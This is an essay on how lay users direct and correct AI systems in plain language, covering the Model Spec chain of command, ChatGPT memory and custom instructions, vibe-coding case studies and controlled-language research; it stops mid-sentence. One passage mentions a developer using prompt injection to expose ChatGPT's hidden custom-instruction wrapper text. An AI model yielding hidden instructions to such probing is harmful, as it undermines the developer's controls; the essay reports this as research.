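# How Ordinary Users Instruct and Correct AI Systems in Plain Language, and What Safe Programming by Conversation Would Require

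## What a lay user can and cannot change by talking to an AI system

Programming by conversation means directing a computer in ordinary sentences instead of a programming language. Large language models made this available to the general public. These are programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a text they receive, and they can now write working software. Many of their users are lay users, people without training in programming or machine learning. A lay user may ask a chatbot for advice, describe an app and receive one, or have an agent sort an inbox. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as files, web pages or databases. How well this works depends on whether the user can say what they want, find out why the system did what it did, correct it, and judge whether to trust the result.

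### Programs, prompts and trained models

Long before chatbots, people who were not professional programmers made and changed software for their own purposes, most often with spreadsheets. This is called end-user programming. In *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011) cite a forecast that in 2012 over 55 million people in the United States would use spreadsheets and databases at work, often writing formulas or queries, while fewer than 3 million would be professional programmers. The paper defines end-user programming by its purpose rather than by the programmer's skill, so an experienced developer writing a script for private use is also doing it. A novice's work gradually stops being end-user programming as other people come to depend on the result. Design and testing then matter more, because there are more uses to plan for and more chances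 for a bug to surface. Errors in private work can also be costly. A Texas oil firm, for example, lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of one wrong spreadsheet formula.

Natural-language programming is telling a computer what to do in ordinary sentences. Some older systems of this kind were really programming languages with English words in them. Each permitted sentence translated into one fixed procedure, and users had to learn which sentences were allowed. A language model accepts any sentence. This made vibe coding possible, which is building software by describing it to an AI and judging it by running it, without reading the code. But it also means that a sentence is no longer guaranteed to have exactly one meaning for the machine.

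Ko and colleagues define a program as a collection of specifications that can take variable inputs and that a computing device can execute. The program's text fixes what the device does with each input. If a payroll program overpays someone, a programmer can find the line responsible and change it, and the change stays. A trained model has no such line. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactive AI Alignment* that developers explicitly design the operations of a traditional system, whereas a machine-learning system acquires its computations from examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, the huge set of numbers that turn an input text into an output text, and nobody writes those numbers by hand. A prompt, the text a user gives the model as a request or instruction, is one more input to those weights. It makes some outputs more likely, and the same prompt can produce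 different answers on different occasions.

A lay user who has an AI write an app can instruct the model in plain language, but those instructions do not determine what the model will do. The app itself is an ordinary program, so its code determines its behaviour, but the user cannot read that code.

### A request from a school office

Suppose a school secretary wants to stop collecting paper slips and types into an app-building chatbot: "Make an app where parents can sign their child up for the museum trip and tell us about any medical needs. Each parent may see only their own child's medical notes."

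Any colleague in the office would understand this request, but it is incomplete as a specification, a statement of what a program must and must not do. It is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open choices that matter to the person who made it: how the app establishes who is whose parent, whether separated parents both get access, which teachers may read the notes, and what happens to the notes after the trip. It also falls at the difficult end of Ko and colleagues' scale, since the secretary wants the app to save herself paperwork but a few hundred parents will rely on it.

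### From the sentence to the answer

When the secretary presses Enter, the product adds her sentences to the context window, which is the text a model can use when it writes its next words. The window also contains instructions from the company that trained the model and from the developer of the app-building service, the conversation so far, and perhaps notes from earlier conversations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests its models on short conversations that can mix system, developer, user, assistant and tool messages. A tool message contains the result of something like a web search or a database query. The secretary sees her own messages and the replies, but usually little of the rest.

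These instructions can conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, handles conflicts through a chain of command, which the company explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model is meant to follow the one with more authority. Developers and users cannot override hard rules, but they can change defaults such as tone or length. The company revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer within both. The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. So if the developer of the app-building service has told the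 model to use a particular database, the secretary's instructions apply only within that choice, and she may never learn that the developer made it.

OpenAI also trains its models to follow the ranking, rather than writing it in as a rule, as a programmer would in ordinary software. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models fall short of the document. Training can lag behind the latest version, can accidentally teach contrary behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in a new situation. OpenAI made the same admission with the October revision, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

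The model writes its output piece by piece from the combined text. Many current models first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. Products often show users only a summary of this text, and whether the text reflects what drove the answer is a separate question. The model then answers or, if it is working as an agent, acts. An agent repeats this loop many times. To build the sign-up app, it may write a file, run it, receive an error message and write a correction, with each result added to the context window before the next step. The finished app can depend on dozens of choices that the secretary, who typed only two sentences, never considered.

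Some of those choices will be guesses. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what the current interaction contains, which rarely includes the user's full situation. If a court order bars a father from his daughter's records, the model has no access to that fact until someone types it in or connects a file that contains it.

### What the user's words reach

A user who dislikes a result can change several things, which differ in how long they last. ChatGPT, as OpenAI's help pages described it in autumn 2026, offers these:

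| What the user changes | How | How far the change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Send another message | Later replies in the same chat, and other chats if memory carries it over |
| Standing instructions | Write them in the settings: up to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans, 5,000 on the others | All chats |
| Saved memory | Tell ChatGPT to remember, correct or forget something, or edit the memory in the settings | Later chats |
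| Permissions | Connect or disconnect an outside app such as Gmail | What the system can open from then on |

Standing instructions add text to the context window, and the model may or may not obey them. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, compares their effect to that of the system messages that developers write. When the feature appeared in 2023, the software developer Simon Willison's *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* reproduced the hidden text that ChatGPT wrapped around a user's profile. In that text, OpenAI told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. OpenAI may have since changed the wording, but the case shows that other people's words can frame a user's own before the model processes them. It is also unclear when an edit takes effect. OpenAI writes in one place on the help page that an edit applies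 at once to all chats, including existing ones, and in another that it shows only in future conversations.

Memory has moved away from things the user deliberately writes down. From April 2024, users could ask ChatGPT to save a note, which stayed the same until someone edited it. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a system that works in the background, condensing past chats into a description of the user and supplying relevant parts to later chats. The system also updates that description over time, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July" after the trip. This spares users a lot of repetition, but text they did not write, and may not have read, shapes the answers.

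Users can read and correct a summary of this memory. However, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the summary leaves some things out and that the list of sources that may appear under a reply does not always show every factor behind it. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but does not delete it at the source, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. If the secretary had once pasted a child's diagnosis into a chat, removing it would require her to delete the chat and any saved memory of it, then check the summary, her stored files and her connected apps. Under the October Model Spec, in an example from Infobae, a model comparing job offers may use a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes that assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

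Permissions work differently from the other items in the table. The instruction "Do not look in my email" works only if the model follows it. Disconnecting the email account cuts off future access whatever the model writes, although earlier chats that used the emails remain.

None of this alters the trained weights, which the system reads but does not change when it computes an answer. If the secretary explains that separated parents need separate logins, her explanation is stored as text in her conversation and perhaps in her memory summary. A secretary at another school who makes the same request the next day gets the same model, with the same tendency to overlook the point. The first secretary's correction could still affect a later model indirectly, because OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on.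 However, she cannot decide what that model learns or find out whether her correction influenced it.

### Where the trip app can go wrong

Conversation is one part of directing a system. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, name three human abilities that successful delegation to AI requires. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to it what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when the normal means of comprehension and instruction have failed. They discuss whether control is just another kind of instruction, since one could describe unplugging a machine as an instruction that the laws of physics carry out. They treat unplugging as a special case because it can override every other channel. Their report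 concerns the risk of human extinction, but the definitions apply at any scale.

In interface design, Donald Norman, who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*, describes two problems that users face. The gulf of execution is the problem of working out what input will achieve a goal, and the gulf of evaluation is the problem of understanding what state the system is now in. Terry and colleagues adapt these ideas to systems in which the user describes an outcome and the machine chooses the operations. They distinguish specification alignment (user and system agree on what to do), process alignment (they agree on how to do it) and evaluation alignment (the user gets help in verifying and understanding the result). Specification alignment mostly concerns the gulf of execution, and evaluation alignment mostly concerns the gulf of evaluation. Process alignment concerns both, because a user may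 want to control how the system does the task and may also need to see how it was done to make sense of the result.

The two schemes fit together fairly well. Specifying is instruction, while following the process and evaluating the result both draw on comprehension. Terry and colleagues don't give control its own heading, but they mention stopping a running system under process. Control needs its own heading here because the trip app can also fail at that point.

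Terry and colleagues say that specification alignment takes more than a clear request. The user also has to confirm that the system's interpretation matches her own, and refine it until it does. A read-back helps her do this by restating how the system understood the request. The system might tell the secretary, "Parents log in with an email address and see the notes for their child." She would probably approve that and miss the case of the separated parents, because a read-back reveals only the choices it mentions. Terry and colleagues accept that a system can often act first and check afterwards, since a poor draft is easy to redo, but they want it to check first when an action is costly, has safety implications or cannot be undone. By that standard, the system could mock up the sign-up page before checking with the secretary, but should check before emailing a live link to every family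 in the school.

Now suppose the system interprets the request correctly but uses a bad method. The finished page fetches every child's medical notes from the database, then displays only those for the logged-in parent's children. The app appears to do what the secretary asked, but it sends every note to every parent's phone or laptop, where anyone who knows how to inspect a web page can read it. Terry and colleagues describe a possible aid they call a surrogate process, a simplified version of the machine's method that the user can read and edit. In their example, a spreadsheet system turns the code it has generated into plain-language steps, the user edits the steps, and the system writes new code from them. A step that read "load all medical notes" would give the secretary a chance to catch the fault, if she knew that a page can load notes without showing them.

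Evaluating the program is harder than it looks to the secretary. She logs in as a test parent, sees one child's notes and no others, and is satisfied. But the word "only" in her request covers every parent and every route to the data, and she has tried one of each. Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying that an output meets the goal from understanding the output, which requires more of the user. They note that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary piece of code is correct. People can do much better with particular programs. For users with little coding knowledge, Terry and colleagues suggest aids such as comments in the code, a plain-language explanation, a diagram, and a trial run in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). The secretary's program would look perfect in a trial run, and an explanation would help only if it included where the filtering happens. The gap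 between output and user is already wide for a secretary with several hundred lines of code to check, and they worry that it may become impossible to close for very advanced systems.

Suppose a parent phones to say that he can read another child's epilepsy plan in the app. The secretary types "take the app down" and the chatbot replies that it has done so. She has given an instruction but does not have direct control, because the instruction works only if the agent has the access it needs and uses it properly. The published copy may be running on another company's servers, under an account that the agent opened during setup. For control, she needs a switch that works whatever the model does, such as a button in the hosting service's settings that unpublishes the page or cuts its link to the database, and she needs to have found it before an emergency. The switch cannot remove notes that have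 already reached other families' phones.

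## The view that ordinary language is now enough

Some people think plain language now works as a way to program. They would tell the school secretary to go ahead and describe her sign-up app, try it, say what is wrong with it, and repeat until it does what she wants. The best-known slogans for this view come from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI and used to direct AI at Tesla, although his own position is narrower than the slogans.

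### From COBOL to vibe coding

The ambition to program in ordinary language is much older than chatbots. *Good Vibrations* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) traces it to COBOL, a business programming language whose designers borrowed English-like wording so that more people could use it, and to a later family of languages whose promoters promised "programming without programmers". A few early AI systems accepted ordinary sentences. SHRDLU carried out commands about a small world of blocks, and LUNAR turned questions about Apollo geology into database queries. They could do this because their makers had limited sentences to a few subjects chosen in advance.

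Language models trained on code removed that limit. According to Communications of the ACM, Karpathy posted soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 that English was the hot new programming language. In a June 2025 talk, covered in Conffab's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he called language models a new kind of computer that people program in English. Karpathy's *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026) divides the history of software into three stages. People first wrote explicit code, then trained neural networks on data they had chosen, and now write prompts. In the third stage, the model is an interpreter, and users direct it through the text in its context window.

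Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. He wrote that he forgot "that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back without comment, which usually fixed the errors. When that failed, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away.

People have since used the term more loosely. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources and gives two definitions. The minimum definition requires only that someone states what they want mainly in natural language and steers a model that writes and revises the code. The strict definition adds Karpathy's habit of judging the code mainly by what it does, with little or no reading of it. A professional can switch between these two ways of working, but a lay user can only work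 in the strict way.

In a review of 2025 that MarketNews carried, Karpathy called programming "something anyone can do" and argued that ordinary people gain more from language models than professionals do. Companies such as Replit and Lovable sell platforms on which a customer describes an app in a chat box and the platform writes, runs and hosts it. These companies have a financial interest in people believing that a description is enough. Popularity is also poor evidence for that belief. Pimenova and colleagues report that a Reddit forum for vibe coding, opened six days after Karpathy's post, had more than 150,000 members by September 2025, but that number measures interest and not how many members got the app they wanted.

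### Why describing and trying might be enough

The argument begins with a model's ability to use general knowledge to fill in what a short request leaves out. In ordinary code, anything the programmer leaves out is missing. Karpathy gives the example of installing OpenClaw, a piece of agent software. A conventional installation script has to anticipate every kind of computer, so it grows very long. OpenClaw came instead with a block of text to paste into an agent, which looks at the machine, works out what it needs and fixes problems as they come up. If an agent can fill in these details for an installation, it should also know what a login page is without the secretary having to explain it.

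She also doesn't need to read the code if she can see what it does. Karpathy tested this with MenuGen, an app that turns a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. He had little experience of web development and wrote none of the code directly, and he admits in *Vibe coding MenuGen* that he basically didn't know how the app worked. It still worked well enough to take paying customers. He later saw a version that needed no app. The user gives the photo to Google's Gemini model, asks it to draw the dishes onto the menu, and has only the resulting picture to inspect.

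Another claim is that mistakes are easy to fix, because the user can describe the problem and ask again. The evidence for this is mixed. While building MenuGen, Karpathy noticed that the model was matching payments to customers by email address, so someone who paid with one address and logged in with another might never have received the credits they bought. The model corrected the code after one message from him, but he had to spot the flaw first, and he is an experienced programmer. Sometimes asking again doesn't work. In *An experiment in vibe coding*, Lawson (2025) describes handing the app builder Bolt to his wife, who had some experience with web pages but was not a programmer. The model got stuck in a loop of errors, and nothing she tried got it out.

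Defenders of the view can answer that such stories soon go out of date, because each new model reduces what the user has to know. In 2025 Karpathy built the first version of MenuGen very quickly and felt 80% done when he was closer to 20%. Most of the remaining work was setting up access keys, logins, payments and a domain name on other companies' settings pages. He spent an hour on keys that he had to enter by hand on the hosting site, and discovered that the host had put his unfinished private project on a public address. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). At the Sequoia event that spring he proposed a test for the next stage, which he still described as a hope. A user would type "build MenuGen" and the finished app would appear on the internet without the user touching anything else.

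The wider literature gives the view only modest support. Of the 159 sources on outcomes in the review by Siddeeq and colleagues, 109 report on productivity, and 22 of those offer only assertions. Most comparable sources describe faster work in the short term and code that is harder to maintain in the long term. Siddeeq and colleagues rate the evidence for both findings as weak because some sources report the opposite. They also found more reports of prototypes than of software in real use.

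### A school-trips app in seven minutes

A case from Romania is similar to the secretary's. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how co-author Cristina Mancas, a primary-school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software development, built an app for managing school trips. She used Google AI Studio, a browser-based prototyping tool. She was better prepared than most teachers would be. She had completed an online Google course on AI, making more than 20 pieces of work with Google's tools during it, and was skilled at using apps made with Microsoft Access, a database program. Her co-author, Christian Mancas, works in a university department of mathematics and computer science and had built her earlier apps.

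The written specification, several hundred words in Romanian, explained with examples what schools, classes, students and trips are and how they relate. Students had to be born after 2013 and be at least six when they enrolled. A class had between 10 and 27 students, nobody could be in two classes in one year, and only students of a class could join its trips. The document also listed the reports she wanted, such as students who had not paid by the day before a trip, and gave the background colour of the menu. Christian Mancas added four technical statements to shorten the text and reduce the risk of serious bugs. One required "referential integrity", which means that no record may point to one that doesn't exist.

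Google AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes and described it as meeting all the requirements. Publishing it took three more minutes. Christian Mancas made an Access version by hand in about four hours. Testing the generated app took two people more than 24 hours.

Much of the app was good. Its Romanian was excellent, and it came with plausible sample data, including real schools and tourist sights. It rejected duplicate students. When a teacher added someone to a class, the list showed only children who were old enough and not already enrolled that year. The functions for enrolling or copying whole groups of students worked.

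Other parts did not follow the specification. Mancas and Mancas had asked for an Access application but got a web app that imitated one, which they could not download. The calendar control blocked birth dates that were too early, but the app accepted any date a user typed, including dates in the future. The query for students who had not paid listed every student on every trip. In two of the tables of totals, the headings were one column too far to the left, so the numbers appeared under the wrong labels.

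The specification also left out some rules. One, that the same class can't make the same trip twice on one day, was omitted deliberately to see whether the system would work it out. The system inferred neither this rule nor the rule that a class's trips must take place during or just after its school year. It allowed one trip to be moved to 2030 and then to the year 1.

Mancas and Mancas nevertheless list among the app's best features that it enforces all the rules they asked for, but their own test of typed birth dates contradicts this. They also conclude that almost anybody can vibe code successfully, which one case can't support, particularly when a database expert wrote part of the specification and checked the database. The case does suggest that a teacher who knows exactly what she needs can get a useful approximation of it within minutes, in her own language. It also offers some support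 for judging an app by running it, since Cristina Mancas tested how the app behaved, which took patience more than coding skill, and a non-programmer can find a fault like the typed birth date.

The authors promise in the introduction to describe how the bugs were corrected, but the paper contains no corrections. They planned to send the list of faults to Google AI Studio and test the new version for a later paper. Much of the argument that ordinary language is enough rests on the claim that errors are easy to fix by asking again, which this study was well suited to test but did not.

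### Clinicians who build their own tools

Perhaps the best argument for vibe coding is that the alternative is often no software at all. In their review *Vibe coding for clinicians*, Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to hospitals, where many small problems are too specialised to interest a software company. They compare the present to the arrival of the personal computer, when people who knew their own budgets and small businesses made spreadsheets and databases for them. They are clinicians with varying programming skill who took up vibe coding early, so they write as advocates.

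One example is a calculator for eye injections. Patients receive these every 4 to 16 weeks, and when someone misses an appointment, the clinician has to count the weeks since the last injection by hand. A few plain-language prompts on a browser-based platform produced a page that does the counting. It took less than fifteen minutes to make and saves about 30 seconds per patient. Another, the Cataract Calendar, prints a personal schedule of eyedrops for patients after surgery. It won a hospital innovation contest, and its makers built the prototype in Lovable. Before relying on it in routine care, they still planned to check its quality, review how it handles information and study whether it helps patients.

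Ong and colleagues sort such tools by who depends on them:

| Tier | Kind of tool | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal use, no patient data, no bearing on clinical decisions | The maker's own testing and a record of the prompts |
| 2 | Administrative tool for a team or department | A second person to review the logic, a named person to maintain it, notice to the IT or information governance team |
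| 3 | Patient-facing, handles identifiable data, or may influence clinical decisions | Formal validation and institutional review before use, with professional developers strongly recommended |

Although the injection calculator is in tier 1, somebody reviewed its code by hand before use, which goes beyond vibe coding in the strict sense. Ong and colleagues also call a grounding in the basics of coding perhaps the most essential requirement for vibe coding well, and warn that beginners may feel confident in a tool while its code becomes impossible to maintain. They are not claiming that language is enough. The secretary's app, which holds children's medical notes, would belong in tier 3 by their standard. In *Vibe Coding*, Fowler (2026) similarly writes that people with no programming knowledge can use the technique, but that its results often have problems with correctness, security and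 maintenance, so it best suits disposable software for a limited audience.

### Anyone can edit a prompt

A more basic objection is that users can change an instruction without knowing what the change will do. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance*, examined claims from 287 papers about system-level instructions, which include developers' instructions and a user's standing ones. Some of the papers praise how easily anyone can change a model's behaviour by editing these instructions. Others found the effects so hard to predict that, in the words of one, users "are essentially operating blind". Models lost track of instructions in long or conflicting contexts, and reordering instructions alone could make the output less stable.

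Neumann and colleagues argue that people read instructions with a human sense of obligation and intent, and so assume that the system follows any well-written rule. They worry mainly about regulators, who may ask to see a company's instructions and believe that reading them is enough to check its product. But the secretary could make the same mistake with her sentence about medical notes. The papers that Neumann and colleagues reviewed date from 2022 to 2025, so some of the failures have probably become rarer. They argue that better models would not solve the problem, because the text of an instruction would still not be evidence of what the system does.

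The natural reply is that people learn most tools by trial. Few drivers could explain how their brakes work, but they know from experience how the car stops. Karpathy, who says language models come with no manual, takes roughly this attitude. He advises users to be suspicious of the models and find out over time where they work. This seems right for the injection calculator, because the clinician can check a few dates against a calendar and the code will do the same thing tomorrow. It is less convincing for standing instructions, because the model has to apply them afresh in every reply, and a company can change the instructions that take priority over them without notice.

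Errors made during trial may also harm someone other than the person who writes the prompt. Neumann and colleagues raise this concern about whole communities, and it applies to a school too. If the trip app shows one family's medical notes to another, the error harms the child. Karpathy doesn't extend the reply to such cases. In the Sequoia talk he said that vibe coding raises the floor of what everyone can make, but he gave professional software development a separate name, "agentic engineering", because people remain responsible for the software's quality and security. He also thought understanding was still the bottleneck, since nobody can direct agents well without it.

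## The view that words need an exact or visible form beside them

Karpathy's remark about understanding raises the question of what people who can't read code could understand instead. One answer is that their words need to be paired with something more definite, which they can check and the machine will follow. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought this should be formal notation, such as mathematics or a programming language. Researchers in human-computer interaction have looked instead to parts of the interface, such as menus, sliders and lists of steps. Dijkstra and these researchers agree that a sentence alone leaves too much undecided, but he expected users to learn far more.

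### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978) answers people who found it a burden to give computers exact instructions and wanted machines that would accept ordinary English or Dutch. They argued that such machines would be more complicated but would make life easier for their users. Dijkstra agreed that the machines would be more complicated but doubted that they would make life easier. The proposal assumes a fixed amount of work that a designer can move from the person to the machine. But communicating across an interface is also work, and changing the interface can increase that work on both sides. For example, if a machine guesses what its user means, the user has to check the guesses.

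Dijkstra thought formal notation was worth the effort of learning because it rules out nonsense. A formal text has to obey a few simple rules, and a computer can reject one that breaks them. A spreadsheet, for example, shows an error if someone asks it for the average of a column of names. Ordinary speech has no such check, and Dijkstra wrote that its "naturalness" comes down to how easily we can use it for statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, while the symbols of Descartes, Leibniz and others now let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. This history is very compressed, but his argument about computers doesn't depend on it.

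Dijkstra had made a related point about reading programs in an earlier letter, *Some Comments on the Aims of MIRFAC*. MIRFAC, an early 1960s project, combined mathematical notation with plain English, partly so that someone who understood the problem but not programming could check the program. Dijkstra replied that such a person could check it but would not find the errors, because conversation trains people to work out what a speaker means and overlook the nonsense in what they said. A lay reader would see familiar words, recognise the problem and be satisfied. If he was right, putting a program into plain English does not by itself make it checkable.

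### One sentence, two programs

Suppose the school secretary asks for "the daily average number of sign-ups" for the museum trip. Over five days, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 28 parents signed up, with the jump on the last day coming after she sent a reminder. If the numbers are in cells B2 to B6 of a spreadsheet, two different one-line programs satisfy her request:

| Program | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
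| `=AVERAGE(B2:B6)` | The mean: the total divided by five | 8 |
| `=MEDIAN(B2:B6)` | The median: the middle value when the numbers are in order | 3 |

The median is better if she wants to know what a normal day looks like, and the mean is better if she wants to work back to the total. Her sentence doesn't settle it. This supports Dijkstra, because a person who writes the formula has to choose one, while a person who writes the sentence may never notice the choice. But it also shows a limit to his argument, since the notation allows both formulas and so can't reveal which is wrong for her.

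Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, found mistakes of this kind in code from language models. One program was supposed to change a single named setting on a computer. The code was valid, but it would also have overwritten other settings whose names began with the same letters.

They use sets to describe the general problem. Let *U* be the programs that would satisfy the user, and let *S* be the programs that satisfy the written specification. If the specification is accurate but incomplete, *U* lies inside *S*, and *S* also contains programs that the user would reject. A computer can check whether a program is in *S*, but it can't directly check whether the program is in *U*, because *U* exists only in the mind of a user who can't read the program. In their example, the request "create a file at /some/path"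 doesn't specify what the file contains, who owns it or who may open it.

Language models have changed who writes the formal text. People can now program machines in their native tongues, though Dijkstra suspected such machines would be as hard to make as to use. The spreadsheet still needs a formula, but a model writes it from the secretary's sentence. If she doesn't specify the mean or the median, the model will pick one.

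In *On the success of 'natural language programming'* (2025), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, replies to Dijkstra that programming has always worked through conversation in natural language. He points out that almost every program begins as somebody's vague request, which programmers clarify by asking, for example, whether a customer who wants a daily average means the mean or the median. Language models let the computer take part in that conversation. On this view, several rounds of correction are how people arrive at a specification, and they don't show that language has failed.

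This is a good reply, since Dijkstra's note says little about the talking that comes before the formal text. It works best when somebody can tell that another round is needed. If the secretary's screen shows an 8, for example, nothing about the number would prompt her to ask what kind of average it is. Brooker concedes that the need for another round may not be obvious, and that some programs need exact answers for reasons such as security or law. For those programs, he expects people to go back to programming languages at times, or to have the customer review a restatement of the rules.

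With larger programs, the number of choices grows. Gabriella Gonzalez's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) uses Dijkstra's argument against people who hope to replace code with written specifications. Gonzalez's example is OpenAI's specification for Symphony, a program for managing coding agents, which OpenAI published so that readers could have an agent build their own version. The document includes formulas, lists of database fields and passages that are close to code. Gonzalez gave it to the coding agent Claude Code and asked for a version in Haskell. The resulting program had several bugs, and after Claude had fixed them, the program still made no progress on a simple test task. One attempt doesn't show that agents can't build from specifications, and the document was only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code. But someone had to decide on the formulas, and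 most lay users could not have written or checked them.

The method in *NL2RCtrl* (2026) partly avoids the choice. It has a language model translate the same requirement into logic several times, groups the translations that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups by how often they occur. It then combines enough of the top-ranked readings into one specification to keep the risk of violating the user's intention below a set level. If it can't, it produces no specification. Similarly, the secretary's spreadsheet could show both averages. This won't help when the readings conflict, as when one would let a separated father open his daughter's medical notes and the other wouldn't.

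### English with fixed rules

Another approach is to make the formal notation look like English. A controlled language is a restricted part of a natural language in which each permitted sentence has one meaning for the computer. In 1996, Fuchs and Schwitter introduced such a language in *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, for people who know a subject but not formal logic. Its verbs must be in the present tense and active voice, and it does not allow vague words such as "might" and "probable".

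One of their examples, about a cash machine, is "The customer enters a card with a code." In ordinary English, this could mean that the card carries the code or that the customer enters the code along with the card. Attempto, the system that processes the language, always connects "with a code" to the act of entering, and then shows the user how it has grouped the words. A user who meant that the card carries the code has to write "a card that carries a code". Fuchs and Schwitter acknowledge that people need training before they can use the language.

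These rules remove the ambiguity for the machine, but writers can still misunderstand them. Kuhn (2009), in *How Controlled English can Improve Semantic Wikis*, tested this with AceWiki, a website where people record facts in Attempto's English. Its editor offers only words that can come next, so users can't write an ungrammatical sentence. The participants were mostly students, with no particular background in formal logic. In one experiment, 20 people without instructions got 80% of their sentences right. In a later one, six people got 67% right after a 45-minute lesson.

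Of the later group's 37 incorrect sentences, 23 had "a" where the writer probably meant "every". In Attempto, "A student studies at a university" means only that at least one student does. Kuhn suspects that the mistake became more common because AceWiki had removed its templates for "every" sentences, and says the groups were too small for statistical conclusions. Still, the writers read familiar words in their ordinary sense, which is very close to what Dijkstra predicted for MIRFAC. Kuhn's remedy was to have the editor show the question "Did you mean *every*?" whenever a sentence began with "a".

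Language models can now do the translating. In Astrogator, which Councilman and colleagues built for programs that manage computers, the user confirms a formal query in wording close to English, and a verifier checks the model's code against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed 83% of the correct programs and caught 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure how well the verifier compares code with a query. A user who misreads the query, as Kuhn's students misread "a student", could still get a verified program that does the wrong thing.

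Exact wording in an ordinary prompt gives less protection, because a model can depart from it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that even when a prompt asks for controlled English, nothing guarantees a model will stay within the permitted sentences. Jin (2025), in *FASTRIC*, wrote instructions for a kindergarten maths tutor at four levels of formality and scored how closely models followed the intended procedure, with 1 as a perfect score. ChatGPT-5 scored 0.90 at the third level but only 0.39 at the fourth and most formal. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.00 at the second, third and fourth levels. Newer models may not have this particular weakness, but they can still depart from a formally worded prompt.

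### Restating the code in plain steps

If lay users won't learn a notation, the interface could show them the exact form in a way they can read. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) tried this with spreadsheets in *What It Wants Me To Say*. They address the problem of abstraction matching, where a user may know what they want but still have to find words at the right level of detail for the system to do it. In their solution, grounded abstraction matching, the system turns the request into code and then turns the code back into plain steps, which the user can edit and send again. The steps are "grounded" because they come from the code that ran. The user can also learn from them how to ask for the same thing next time.

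In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts with their total hours in space and a list of their missions. She types "calculate average mission length" and gets a new column with some empty cells. Beneath her request, the system shows two steps. The first adds a column for the result, and the second divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the mission list.

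The code counts missions by looking for "STS", which appears in the names of Space Shuttle flights, so astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle have zero missions and an empty cell. The journalist changes the second step to count the commas in the list and add one. Joseph Acaba, who spent 3,307 hours in space over one Shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission, now gets the right average of 1,653.5 hours. The faulty rule would have given him one mission and an average of 3,307 hours. That number looks plausible, so the journalist would have had trouble spotting the error from the results alone.

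Liu and colleagues used fixed rules, not a language model, to turn code into steps. To check that the steps worked as instructions, they had the system generate new code from them. The new code gave the same output as the old about 85% of the time. In the other cases, a user who resubmitted the steps unchanged would have got a different result.

They then gave 24 people three spreadsheet tasks. Half used the restated steps, and the other half used a version that encouraged general good practice, such as splitting a task into parts and stating the kind of result they expected. Everyone finished every task. The group with restated steps took about 33 minutes on average and the other group about 28. Neither this difference nor the difference in number of requests was statistically significant.

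Seeing the steps helped people recover from mistakes. On the longer tasks, people who saw them could more easily recognise a half-right answer and build on it, while the others more often started over. One participant, asked to count how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, saw from the steps that the system had used the "Host City" column and redirected it to the "Winner" column. In interviews, people also said the steps made them more confident in the results. But only three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience, and the tables had about 25 rows, few enough to check by eye.

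Steps written in plain language can also leave a choice unstated. Liu and colleagues had to pick between words that people understand and words that steer the model well, such as "average" or "mean". If the secretary's system restated its formula as "calculate average", it would repeat the word that caused the problem. More recent work uses language models to write the descriptions, and *SODBench* (2025) provides 111 pairs of spreadsheet code and plain-language descriptions for testing them. Models can describe code that the fixed rules don't cover, but their descriptions may not match the code.

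### Clicking and typing on the same map

Users can also change a program without describing the change. In direct manipulation, they click, drag or adjust something on the screen and see the effect at once. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues combined direct manipulation with prompts in cartokit, a tool for making interactive maps (*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, 2026). The user works with menus, sliders and colour pickers, and cartokit writes the JavaScript for the map.

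Each action in cartokit produces a structured edit, a small instruction in a fixed format, such as one that sets the fill colour of a certain layer. The current program is the result of applying all the edits in order:

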